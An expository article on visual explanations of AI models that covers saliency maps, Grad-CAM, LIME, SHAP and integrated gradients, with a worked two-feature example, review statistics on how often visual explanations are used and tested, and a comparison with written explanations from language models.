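# Visual explanations of AI: why they dominate, how people interact with them and how they are tested

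## What a visual explanation is

A visual explanation of an AI system is a picture that helps people understand why the system produced a particular output, or how it behaves in general. Such pictures belong to explainable AI (XAI), a field that develops methods for making AI models understandable to people. The best-known visual explanations are for programs that recognise what a photograph shows.

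In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) gave one such program a photograph of a dog and a cat. The program rated the label "boxer", a breed of dog, at 0.40 and the label "tiger cat" at 0.1. The paper's technique, also called Grad-CAM, then produced a coloured overlay for each label, with red marking the regions that counted most. The colour is concentrated on the dog for "boxer" and on the cat for "tiger cat". From the two numbers alone, a reader could not tell whether the program had based "boxer" on the dog or on something in the background.

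### How a classifier arrives at a label

The program in this example is a classifier, a model that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of categories, or classes. Its output for one input is a prediction. To make a prediction, the classifier computes a number for every class, the class score, and a higher score means stronger support for that class. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

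P(boxer) = exp S(boxer) / Σ exp S(k)

Here S stands for the class score and the sum runs over all classes k. The probability of "boxer" can therefore rise either because its own score goes up or because the scores of other classes go down. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), an early paper on explaining image classifiers, used the raw scores to focus on the class in question alone.

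The classifier receives the photograph as a grid of numbers. In the usual format, each point (pixel) of a greyscale image holds a value from 0 for black to 255 for white (Birchfield, 2026, *Introduction to Computer Vision*). A colour image holds three values per pixel, for red, green and blue.

The simplest conceivable classifier would multiply each of these numbers by a fixed weight and add up the results:

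score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

In principle, anyone can read such a model. The weight w₁ is the effect of the value x₁ on the score, whatever the other pixels contain. Simonyan and colleagues begin with this linear case because it lets them define a pixel's importance simply as the size of its weight.

A neural network passes an image's pixel values through many layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and applies a non-linear step, such as replacing negative results with zero. Training adjusts the weights over many labelled examples until the outputs fit the labels. Because of the non-linear steps, a pixel no longer has one fixed effect on the score. Brightening it may raise the score for "boxer" in one photograph and leave it unchanged in another, depending on the surrounding pixels.

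People often call these models black boxes, although an engineer who has the model can print out every weight. The printout does not help because a single prediction can involve millions of multiplications, and no person can follow them from input to output, as Molnar (2025) points out in the textbook chapter *Methods Overview*. Bau (2024), in *Salience Maps*, adds that the inputs mean very little on their own, which would be a problem even if the computation were short. One pixel from a dog's ear is only a shade of brown, whereas people can reason about inputs such as age, weight and heart rate.

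### Attributions, saliency maps and heatmaps

The overlays on the dog and the cat are drawn from sets of scores called attributions. Each score measures how much one part of an input contributed to one prediction. An input with p parts has p scores for a given class, R₁ to Rₚ. A score is positive if the part supported the class and negative if it counted against it. Because the scores depend on both the input and the class, one photograph can have two quite different overlays.

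Whoever produces the explanation chooses what counts as a part, which may be a pixel, a patch of neighbouring pixels with similar colours, a word or a column in a table. It need not be anything the model works with. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a text classifier that represents words as long lists of numbers, which a reader can't understand, while the explanation refers only to whether each word is present.

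A saliency map is an attribution drawn over the input so that the high-scoring regions stand out. A heatmap is any picture that shows numbers as colours, such as a weather map of temperatures. Many saliency maps are heatmaps, but not all. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reproduces a photograph of a lighthouse with its Grad-CAM scores drawn both as a heatmap and as segments that cover only the most relevant 5% of the image. Some papers also use "saliency map" for the grid of scores before it is drawn, and Molnar's chapter *Saliency Maps* lists other names, including "sensitivity map", "pixel attribution map" and "feature relevance".

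### The same idea on an image, a sentence and a table row

Ribeiro and colleagues define explaining a prediction as presenting "textual or visual artifacts" that relate the components of an input to the model's output. The definition isn't limited to photographs, and their method, LIME, handles images, text and tables.

Molnar's chapter *LIME* applies the method to a photograph of home-made bread in a bowl. The classifier's top label is "Bagel", with a probability of 0.77, but there are no bagels in the bowl. The explanation of this mistake colours patches of the photograph green where they raise the probability of "Bagel" and red where they lower it.

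The same chapter's text example is a comment on a YouTube music video: "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)". A spam filter gives it a 99% probability of being spam. The word "channel!" has a weight of about 6.2, while "visit" and the winking face have weights of zero. An interface could show this by shading only the word "channel!".

A visual explanation can also show which entries in a table row influenced a prediction. In a hypothetical example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts flu from a patient's record. The explanation shows sneezing and headache in green because they support the prediction, and "no fatigue" in red because it counts against it. A doctor can compare this short list with medical knowledge about flu.

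The three examples differ in how much of the original data stays in view. An explanation of a photograph or a sentence can be drawn over the raw data, so the viewer still sees the bread or reads the comment. A table row has no natural appearance to preserve, so software usually draws a chart about the data instead. The *waterfall plot* in SHAP, a software library for attributions, starts from the model's average output. Each feature of one person's record then moves the value up in red or down in blue until it reaches the prediction for that person, in this case whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. Ribeiro and colleagues combine the two styles by highlighting the influential words in a document and showing a bar chart of those words' weights next to it.

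A chart can show how a model's output tends to change with a feature, which highlighting cannot do. A partial dependence plot, for example, is a curve with one feature, such as age, on the horizontal axis and the model's average prediction on the vertical axis. It contains no scores for individuals. Other visual explanations use no scores at all. Some show a typical member of the predicted class next to the input. Counterfactual explanations show a slightly altered version of the input that would have received a different label.

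### One prediction or the whole model, during training or after it

A local explanation, such as the overlay on the boxer, concerns one prediction. A global explanation, such as a partial dependence plot, describes the model's behaviour across a whole dataset. Simonyan and colleagues produce both kinds for image classification. Besides a map for one photograph, they generate an artificial image for a whole class. Starting from an image of zeros, their procedure repeatedly adjusts the pixels to make S(I) − λ‖I‖² as large as possible, where S(I) is the class score of image I and the second term penalises extreme pixel values. The resulting image shows what the network responds to in the class as a whole, without reference to any actual photograph.

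A local explanation may not hold for the whole model. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that features that matter across the model may not matter for a particular case, and the reverse. People can, with some care, generalise from many local explanations. Selvaraju and colleagues did so with a classifier they had trained to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search engine. The overlays showed that the model relied on faces and hairstyles. Men appeared in 78% of the pictures of doctors and women in 93% of the pictures of nurses, and the classifier had picked up the stereotype.

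All the overlays described so far are post hoc explanations, meaning that someone applies an explanation method to a model after training it. The alternative is a model that is readable by design, such as a linear model with a handful of weights or a short decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no questions). A drawing of that tree is also a visual explanation, and it has the advantage of showing the model itself. The boundary is not firm, because a linear model with thousands of inputs may be called readable by design even though nobody could take in all its weights.

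The distinction matters mostly because a post hoc explanation is separate from the model and can differ from it. Faithfulness is the researchers' term for how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed. Selvaraju and colleagues remark that a completely faithful explanation would be the entire description of the model. For a deep network, that description would be too complex for a person to understand, so any explanation a person can take in leaves something out. Molnar writes in *Methods Overview* that attribution methods such as LIME and SHAP are themselves a kind of model on top of the model, and may not be suitable for justifying high-stakes decisions.

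### From scores to use: five links

*Explanation User Interfaces* (Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea of splitting the work into two stages, generating an explanation and presenting it, to DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Splitting it into five stages makes it easier to see where things go wrong, because an explanation can fail at each one. A method computes the scores, software draws them, and a person reads the picture. In some systems, that person can also explore it by asking for more detail or trying out changes. Finally, researchers test whether the explanation does what it should.

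Errors in computing the scores are hard to detect because there is usually no correct answer to compare the scores with. In *Saliency Maps*, Molnar examines why a network labels a photograph of a dog sitting with a book "Greyhound" with a probability of 35%. Two methods highlight the dog and some of the area around the book, but Grad-CAM highlights only the area of the book. The highlighted images cannot show whether the network relied on the book or Grad-CAM failed on this image.

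A drawing can mislead viewers even when the scores behind it are accurate. One figure in the Grad-CAM paper shows strong evidence in red in most of its coloured panels but in blue in the panels from another technique. A viewer who skips the caption will read some of the panels backwards.

To interpret a visual explanation, readers need knowledge that the picture does not supply. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. When it mistook a husky for a wolf, the explanation highlighted the snow. Most people know that snow is not part of a wolf and will spot the problem at once, but on a medical scan the same judgement would take a specialist. Even a knowledgeable reader can learn only a limited amount, because saliency maps show where the relevant information is but, as Müller stresses, not what the model does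 with it. Selvaraju and colleagues concede that the overlay in their own opening example locates the cat but leaves it unclear why the network chose "tiger cat" in particular.

That gap is one reason to give people something to explore. An explanation user interface is the part of a system where users see explanations and can work with them. A fixed overlay on the greyhound photograph cannot show whether the label would change if someone removed the book. An interactive one might, if its designers anticipated that question. If they did not, the controls only add to what the user has to learn.

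Tests of visual explanations can also measure the wrong thing. A program that ignored the classifier and coloured in whatever animal it found in a photograph would produce sensible-looking overlays, and people might well rate them highly. But they would be false as explanations, because they would contain no information about the classifier. Even a faithful map can be unhelpful. If a network uses the whole outline of the dog, an accurate map will cover the whole dog and won't show its owner why the label is "boxer" and not "bulldog".

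## How common visual explanations are, and why

Most explanations that researchers have tested with users are pictures, but nobody has a count for the whole field. Even *Tertiary Review on Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which drew on 40 earlier literature reviews, recorded only whether researchers had studied each combination of method and data, not how often. Existing counts come from narrower samples.

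Cappuccio and colleagues searched three databases for papers on explanation user interfaces published since 2013 and kept 146. They recorded visual explanations 76 times, text 50 times and natural language, which they counted separately, 6 times. Audio, video and physical objects together accounted for another 6. Many interfaces combine visual explanations with text. Heatmaps were the most common type of visual explanation, followed by bar charts and trend lines.

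Visual explanations have a larger lead in healthcare. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) examined 82 user studies in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*. The explanation was purely visual in 58 studies, purely text in 10 and both in 14, so 88% included a visual element.

Both reviews accepted only papers that tested explanations with people. Such papers are a small and probably unusual part of the literature. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) puts their share at 0.7% of the past decade's XAI papers. Cappuccio and colleagues also searched for the words "interface" and "interact", which favours systems that display something on a screen.

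*Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues, 2026) avoids this restriction. It reviewed 371 studies from 2017 to 2024 that applied XAI to scans such as mammograms, whether or not anyone had tested the explanations. Of these, 305 used only post hoc methods. The reviewers classed 163 of the 305 as visualisation, mainly saliency maps and other heatmaps, and 111 as feature relevance, mainly SHAP. Only 7 used text. Counting the visualisation group alone, just over half of the post hoc studies had a visual explanation. The share rises to about 90% if the feature relevance studies also drew their scores as charts, as SHAP's users usually do.

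The popularity of visual explanations is weak evidence of their quality. Of the 371 studies, 178 (48%) reported no validation of the explanation. Among the rest, the most common check was to ask doctors or other users for their judgement, often on whether the explanation matched their own reasoning. A heatmap that highlights the tumour can pass that check even if the network relied on something else. Ten studies used quantitative measures, but Fotopoulos and colleagues note that such measures mostly assessed the model's predictions, not the explanations.

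### Where highlighting leads and where charts do

In systems built for users, overlays on photographs are less common than explanations that score features. In the table of techniques that Cappuccio and colleagues compiled, saliency masks, which highlight part of the input, appear 12 times, while feature importance appears 32 times and Shapley values, the scores that SHAP computes, appear 27 times. This is largely because more of the systems worked with tables (61) than with images (26), text (19) or time series (13).

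Heatmaps can be the most frequent picture even with only 12 saliency masks, because a heatmap can also colour the cells of a table or the hours of a heart recording. The categories also overlap. The scheme counts LIME as feature importance, although LIME can highlight patches of an image, so the true number for highlighting is probably higher than 12.

The healthcare studies follow the same pattern. They most often used tabular data (35 studies, compared with 27 for images) and SHAP (17 studies, compared with 7 for Grad-CAM).

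For images alone, the order reverses. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Image Analysis* (2025) describes Grad-CAM and its variants as dominant in work on X-rays. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) takes its counts from older reviews, one of which lists 9 uses of Grad-CAM in brain imaging and 2 of SHAP. These counts are small but match the general impression among specialists. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) calls saliency maps one of the most dominant approaches to explanation in computer vision.

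Even so, an image does not guarantee an overlay. The figures from Fotopoulos and colleagues differ sharply by type of scan:

| Type of scan | Studies | Using Grad-CAM | Using SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography | 46 | 19 | 3 |
| MRI | 104 | 30 | 22 |
| CT | 139 | 29 | 50 |

A likely reason is radiomics, in which software measures a tumour's size, shape and texture and passes those measurements to the model. Because the model receives a row of a table, the doctor sees a chart about the scan instead of colours on it. SHAP has also become more common relative to Grad-CAM, and in some years it was used more often. Highlighted images have therefore lost share even in radiology, mostly to charts, which are also visual explanations.

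### From printed rules to coloured images

Early AI explanations were text. MYCIN, a program that Stanford University researchers developed in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections, reasoned with several hundred if-then rules written by people. When it asked for a test result, the doctor could type "WHY", and the program printed in English the rule it was trying to apply. Other expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s offered similar explanations. These explanations were faithful because they showed the rules the programs used to reason.

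Neural networks have no such rules to print. In the 1990s researchers tried to extract rules from trained networks, and Cappuccio and colleagues trace this work back to a 1995 survey. Recommender systems, which suggest products or films, relied on text explanations for longer. The first ones were short sentences that attributed a recommendation to something the user had viewed, according to *Display Content, Display Methods and Evaluation Methods of the HCI* (2025). Text was still the most common form of explanation in these systems when Nunes and Jannach surveyed the area in 2017.

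Visual explanations became common with the image classifiers of the 2010s. Simonyan and colleagues published their saliency maps in 2013, and Grad-CAM and LIME followed in 2016. SHAP appeared in 2017, the year DARPA set out its programme for explainable AI. By then, the models people most wanted to explain took photographs as input, so an image was an obvious form for the explanation.

### Why pictures became the usual form

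Review papers tend to explain in only a sentence why visual explanations are the most common. Cappuccio and colleagues say it is "likely" because they are intuitive and accessible. Fotopoulos and colleagues say it is because the methods are easy for researchers to apply and well suited to convolutional networks, the standard neural networks for images. None of these reviews was designed to test causes, but their counts make some causes more plausible than others. The best-supported causes are the influence of image data and the convenience of explaining a finished model.

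When the input is an image, software can draw the explanation over it, so the explanation needs no new visual design. In *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, a survey of research on explaining language-processing models, Calderon and Reichart (2024) argue that text is different, because a score for every word becomes harder to take in as the text gets longer.

This cannot be the only reason, because visual explanations are also the most common kind where the data are not images. Of the 82 healthcare studies, 72 included a visual explanation, but only 27 worked with images and 8 with video. Even if all 35 of those included one, at least 37 studies used visual explanations for other kinds of data, mostly tables and time series.

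Convenience is a more general reason, since post hoc methods don't require retraining the model. In the cancer imaging review, 305 studies used only post hoc methods and 21 used only models that are readable by design. *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics* cites a meta-analysis of 62 studies of clinical decision support in which a similar majority used post hoc methods, and attributes this to a preference for leaving the trained model unchanged.

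This explains why the scores are popular, but not why people draw them as pictures. Once a method has scored a patient's symptoms, a program could equally print "The model relied mainly on sneezing and headache."

Free software may be one reason visual explanations are so common. The SHAP package includes ready-made charts, such as the waterfall plot, so drawing one takes less work than designing a sentence. Calderon and Reichart offer some indirect evidence. Among papers from 2023 and 2024 that did not involve large language models, 17.5% of those from outside language-processing research used LIME or SHAP, compared with 6.3% of those from within it. They attribute the difference partly to well-supported packages, which matter more to people who do not build models themselves. They also suggest that researchers outside the field care less about a model's internal parts, and their data cannot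 separate the two reasons. A stronger test would compare what researchers in one field used before and after a package appeared.

Designers may also choose pictures because they seem to need no training to read. The reviewers' own remarks show that this belief is common, and it can shape designs even if it is false. There is some reason to doubt it, because studies in the cancer imaging review reported that the interpretation of heatmaps is subjective. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) also reports that, in studies of systems that write explanations with language models, users often prefer the written version to raw plots. This preference doesn't show that users understand the text better, but it suggests that some find the plots hard to read.

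A last possible reason for the dominance of visual explanations is that pictures suit the way researchers publish. An author can print four well-chosen overlays in which readers can see that the colour falls on the right object, such as a dog. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* cites a survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences in which one in three relied only on anecdotal evidence. Accepting such evidence would favour methods whose results look convincing at a glance. This reason is still a guess, because textual explanations are just as easy to print and the survey figure does not compare them with visual ones.

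### Written explanations from language models

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, take in and generate text, and visual explanations have no comparable lead for them. Calderon and Reichart describe natural-language explanation as the de facto method for these models. To measure how the kinds of explanation have changed, they retrieved 14,676 papers and had a language model select the 2,009 relevant ones and label the kind of explanation in each. One of them checked a sample of 100 papers by hand and found that more than 90% of the labels were right.

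In language-processing research, the share of papers on attributions fell from about 45% in 2017 to about 30% in 2024, while the share on natural-language explanations rose from about 10% to 25%. In other fields, 48.7% of the 2023 and 2024 papers that used large language models relied on natural-language explanations, compared with 6.2% of those that did not use them.

These figures slightly overstate the decline in visual explanations because the natural-language category includes methods that highlight passages of the input. But the count stops in mid-2024, so it misses the later growth in the use of language models. It also covers research papers, not the explanations people see in products.

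Length is one reason attributions suit these models poorly. Another is that a language model generates its answer piece by piece, and each piece is a prediction with its own attribution, whereas a classifier makes only one prediction. Scoring every word of a 500-word prompt for every word of a 200-word answer would produce 100,000 scores. Researchers can group words into sentences or explain the answer as a whole, but they have to decide what to leave out. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) adds that explanations like those from LIME and SHAP become less reliable, and harder to make intuitive, as the number of dimensions grows.

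The main written alternative is chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) says this can be easier to understand than attributions, but warns that it may not be faithful. The model may reach its answer in some other way and still produce convincing steps. Attributions such as heatmaps can be unfaithful too, but they don't include a written argument that could persuade the reader they are right.

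Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, directly compared attributions with written reasoning. They asked three small language models questions about Wikipedia passages and collected explanations of the answers. GPT-5-mini then predicted how each model would answer another question about the same passage, first without the explanation and then with it. If an explanation conveys how a model behaves, the second prediction should be more accurate. To put attributions in the same format as written reasoning, Hong and Roth inserted the highest-scoring part of the passage into a fixed sentence, such as one stating that the model relied mainly on that text.

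Chain-of-thought reasoning raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 18 to 24 percentage points, depending on the model. Naming the most important sentence raised it by 10 to 17 points, and naming the most important word made almost no difference. Justifications that the models wrote after answering added only about 3 to 4 points, far less than naming the most important sentence, so written explanations are not better as a class.

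Chain-of-thought reasoning is also less successful than it looks. When Hong and Roth used one model's reasoning to predict the other models' answers, much of the benefit remained. Reasoning from Llama, one of the three models, improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and of the other models' answers by 18.2 points on average. Most of the gain must therefore have come from information about the passage and the question that would help predict any model's answers, not from insight into Llama. In one case, the reasoning included the fact that the passage never mentioned an "Office of Eastern Medicine", which made it easy to predict the answer to a follow-up question about when the office was founded.

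The experiment has two further limits as evidence about visual explanations. The predictor was a language model, which may handle long written reasoning better than a busy person would. The experiment also used no pictures, and a word that means little in a fixed sentence might be more useful when highlighted in the passage.

Many systems now also cite sources. Unlike an attribution, a cited source lets readers check whether an answer is true, even if it reveals little about how the model produced the answer. *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026), a user study of systems that retrieve documents before answering, found that naming sources increased trust more than other explanations did, but only for factual or technical questions. Participants largely ignored the sources for subjective questions. Their trust also did not always match the quality of the answers, so the increase is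 not necessarily good.

*PaperTrail* (2026) summarises an experiment where explanations in general made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether those were right or wrong. Sources that people could check reduced reliance on wrong answers and supported reliance on right ones. For someone who only wants to know whether to accept an answer, a good source may be more useful than any explanation of how the model works, visual or written.

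Outside language models, text has so far done little to reduce the dominance of visual explanations. It was the main form in 7 of the 305 post hoc studies of cancer imaging, one of which used GPT-4 to set out the reasoning behind diagnoses from thyroid scans. Language models are more likely to write captions for the charts and heatmaps that other methods produce than to replace them. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* investigates this use. Such captions carry the risks of textual explanations, whose weaknesses, according to *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025), include invented content, oversimplification and selective emphasis.

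Smoother prose doesn't necessarily help either. Hong and Roth also had a language model rewrite their attributions as a fluent sentence and told it to add nothing. The rewritten versions improved predictions by only about 2 points, far less than the stiff template that quoted the most important sentence.

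## How a method decides which parts of the input mattered

Attribution methods compute their scores in different ways. Some measure how steeply the output changes with each part of the input. Others remove parts and run the model again, or track the output on the way from a blank input to the real one. They can give very different scores for the same prediction, as a model with only two features shows:

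f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

The inputs x₁ and x₂ stand for two signs of a dog, ears and a snout, and each is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The output is 1 if at least one sign is present and 0 otherwise. A photograph that shows both signs is the input (1, 1), and a blank picture is the baseline (0, 0), against which a method measures contributions. At (1, 1) the output is saturated, meaning it is already at its maximum and more evidence cannot raise it. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) used a small network that behaves this way in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* to show how two popular kinds of attribution fail.

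### Gradients and guided backpropagation

The saliency maps of Simonyan and colleagues use the gradient, the slope of the class score S with respect to each pixel:

Rᵢ = |∂S/∂xᵢ|

A large value means that a tiny change in the pixel would change the class score a lot. For a colour pixel, the method keeps the largest of the three values. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the values for all pixels at once by working back from the class score through the layers. Each explanation takes one forward and one backward pass, so this method needs less computation than most others, but the software must have access to the network's internals.

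At (1, 1) the features add up to 2, well past the point where the output stops rising. Slightly lowering either feature doesn't change the output, so both gradients are 0. These gradients are correct, but if we read them as measures of importance, we would conclude that neither the ears nor the snout affected the prediction. A common variant multiplies each gradient by the value of its input, which still gives 0.

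Gradients also look noisy on photographs. Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in their survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that in a deep network the gradient can vary almost at random between similar inputs. SmoothGrad (2017) makes many copies of the photograph, adds random noise to each, and averages the resulting gradients. This takes one forward and one backward pass per copy.

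Guided backpropagation (2014) changes the backward pass instead. Where a network replaces negative values with zero, ordinary backpropagation blocks the signal if the value was negative for this photograph. Guided backpropagation also blocks any signal that is itself negative, which produces a crisp map that mostly traces edges. Kares, Speith and colleagues compared it with Grad-CAM and LIME in a user experiment (*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, 2025).

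It has serious weaknesses as an explanation. Blocking negative signals can hide evidence against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues found that the method's maps for the dog and the cat were nearly identical. The maps also change little when someone replaces the network's weights with random numbers. In the two-feature example, both scores are again 0.

### Occlusion

Occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus introduced for image networks, covers one patch p of the photograph, runs the classifier again and records how far the score falls:

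Rₚ = S(x) − S(x with p covered)

The method then moves the patch and repeats the process. Covering a photograph with a 14 × 14 grid of patch positions takes 196 extra runs of the model, but the method needs only the model's output.

In the example, removing the ears leaves the snout, and f(0, 1) is still 1. Removing only the snout also changes nothing, so both features score 0, although removing both would reduce the output to 0. Photographs often contain this kind of redundancy. A larger patch might cover both features, but the map would then be too coarse to separate them.

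RISE, a method from 2018, covers many random places in a photograph at once. A location's score is the classifier's average output over the masked photographs in which that location stayed visible. This tests combinations that a single moving patch does not. Each explanation requires about 8,000 runs of the classifier, according to *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024).

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM scores regions of a photograph using the network's last convolutional layer. Each convolutional layer produces a stack of feature maps, small grids that each record where a certain pattern appears. Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last of these layers because later layers tend to respond to larger patterns, such as parts of objects, but their maps still preserve the rough layout of the photograph.

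The first step is to give each feature map Aᵏ a weight for the class c. The weight is the gradient of the class score, averaged over all Z positions in the map:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S_c/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

The second step multiplies every map by its weight, adds up the results and replaces negative totals with zero:

Lᵢⱼ = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏᵢⱼ)

Suppose Grad-CAM has only two feature maps, with weights of 0.5 and −0.25. At one position their values are 4 and 6, so the weighted total is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. At another position the values are 1 and 4, so the total is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which Grad-CAM sets to 0. Selvaraju and colleagues drop negative totals because those regions probably belong to other classes. When they kept the negative totals, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the target object.

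The output is a grid of scores, 14 × 14 for the networks in the original paper and 7 × 7 for the widely used ResNet-50. Software then enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph. Computing it takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass. An older technique, CAM, produced similar maps but worked only with one network design, so engineers often had to alter and retrain the model first.

Averaging the gradients can lose information. If a feature map counts for the class on the left of the photograph and equally against it on the right, its gradients average to zero and Grad-CAM leaves the map out. HiResCAM, a later variant, avoids this by multiplying gradients and feature maps position by position. Another variant, Score-CAM, uses no gradients. It sets each feature map's weight by masking the image with that map and running the classifier again.

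### LIME

LIME approximates the model with a simpler one that only has to match it near the input being explained. For a photograph, it works in three steps.

First, a segmentation algorithm divides the image into patches of similar pixels, called superpixels. LIME then creates many altered copies, each with a random set of superpixels greyed out, and runs the classifier on all of them. Finally, it fits a linear model g that predicts the classifier's output from a list z of ones and zeros, which records the superpixels that were visible:

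g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₘzₘ

The fit minimises Σ π(z)[f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g), where f(z) is the classifier's output for the altered copy, π(z) gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and Ω(g) penalises complexity in g so that only a few superpixels receive a weight. These weights, w₁ to wₘ, are the attribution. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) points out that the regression runs on the ones and zeros rather than the image, so it cannot separate two details that share a superpixel.

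*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) used 50 superpixels and 1,000 altered copies by default. Fifty superpixels allow more than a quadrillion combinations, so LIME tests only a tiny fraction of them, and a second run can give somewhat different weights.

The two-feature example has only four combinations, so a linear model can be fitted to all of them. If they are weighted equally, the coefficient of x₁ is the average output with x₁ present minus the average with it absent, or 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The coefficient of x₂ is also 0.5, and the constant w₀ is 0.25. The linear model therefore predicts 1.25 at (1, 1), where the true output is 1, because it cannot match a function that levels off.

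LIME itself doesn't weight all cases equally, and this can change the coefficients. Suppose the full input has a weight of 1, the cases with one feature missing have a weight of 0.5 each and the empty case has a weight of 0.1. Both coefficients then fall to 0.2. As the weighting concentrates on cases closer to (1, 1), the coefficients approach the gradient, which is 0.

### Shapley values and SHAP

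The Shapley value comes from a 1953 paper in game theory on dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. For an attribution, the features are the players and the prediction is the payoff. Imagine adding the features one at a time in a random order. A feature's Shapley value is the amount by which it raises the output when it arrives, averaged over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ [|T|!(d − |T| − 1)!/d!] × [v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)]

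The sum runs over every set T of features that does not contain feature i. |T| is the number of features in T, d is the total number of features, and v(T) is the output when only the features in T are present.

In the example, the ears and snout can be added in two orders. Whichever is added first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each feature therefore gets (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, and together they account for the whole output.

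The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- The scores add up to the total being divided.
- Features that contribute equally to every combination get equal scores.
- A feature that never changes the output gets zero.
- If one model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs.

Exact calculation requires up to 2ᵈ evaluations for d features. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at around 20 features, which can require about a million evaluations.

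*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) introduced SHAP, which makes the calculation practical. Its general version, Kernel SHAP, is LIME's regression with a particular choice of weights and no penalty for complexity. These weights force the linear model to match the true output exactly when all features are present and when none are. In the example, it must equal 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 1), which removes the excess of 0.25. The choice of weights matters, since *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) found that LIME's standard weights divide non-linear effects among the features quite differently.

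TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for models built from decision trees, computes exact Shapley values quickly. This is a large part of SHAP's appeal for tabular data.

A model usually cannot run with a missing feature, so v(T) needs a definition. The usual choice fills the gaps with values from other rows of the data, and the scores then explain how the prediction differs from the average one. If features are related, this creates impossible cases, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) instead estimates which values are plausible given the known ones. But a model that uses only weight may then appear to rely on height, because height helps to predict weight. Sarpong and Commey recommend the usual choice as the default for tree models, which makes sense if the aim is to learn which features the model uses.

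### Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT

Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, deals with saturation by measuring the gradient at many points instead of one. It starts from a baseline x′, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line to the actual input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ] dα

In practice, software creates a series of images between black and the photograph, computes the gradient for each image and averages the gradients. It then multiplies each pixel's average gradient by that pixel's total change in brightness. Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough.

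In the example, the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) passes through the points (α, α). The output rises until α reaches 0.5, so both gradients are 1 up to that point and 0 after it. Each gradient averages 0.5 along the line, so each feature scores 0.5. The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

Another advantage of integrated gradients is that it gives identical scores for two networks that compute the same function, even if their layers differ. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), SHAP also has this property, but DeepLIFT, proposed by Shrikumar and colleagues, does not. DeepLIFT works backward through the network once, as a gradient calculation does, but replaces each slope with the change in a unit's output from the baseline divided by the change in its input. It gives 0.5 to each feature in the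 example and takes about as much computation as a single gradient.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values match here only because the example is symmetric. If the input were (1, 3), the Shapley values would still be 0.5 each, because either feature alone would saturate the output. Integrated gradients would give 0.25 to x₁ and 0.75 to x₂, because x₂ grows three times as fast along the line. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a similar case and say that preferring one result is "somewhat subjective".

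### Different questions about the same prediction

None of these methods made an error in the example. They answer different questions:

| Method | Question | Scores for x₁ and x₂ at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Would a tiny change in this feature change the output? | 0 and 0 |
| Occlusion | Would the output change without this feature alone? | 0 and 0 |
| Equally weighted linear fit | How much higher is the output, on average, in cases with this feature than in cases without it? | 0.5 and 0.5 |
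| Shapley value | How much does this feature add, on average, when features arrive in random order? | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients | How much of the rise from the baseline comes from this feature when all features grow together? | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Grad-CAM has no row because this model has no feature maps. On a real network, Grad-CAM shows which regions contain patterns that support the class.

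The differences are also large in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean identical rankings of the features). They argue that such disagreement reveals something about the model only if the methods share the same baseline and the same definition of a missing feature. This is mathematically right, but a doctor who sees a single heatmap usually can't tell which baseline and definition it uses.

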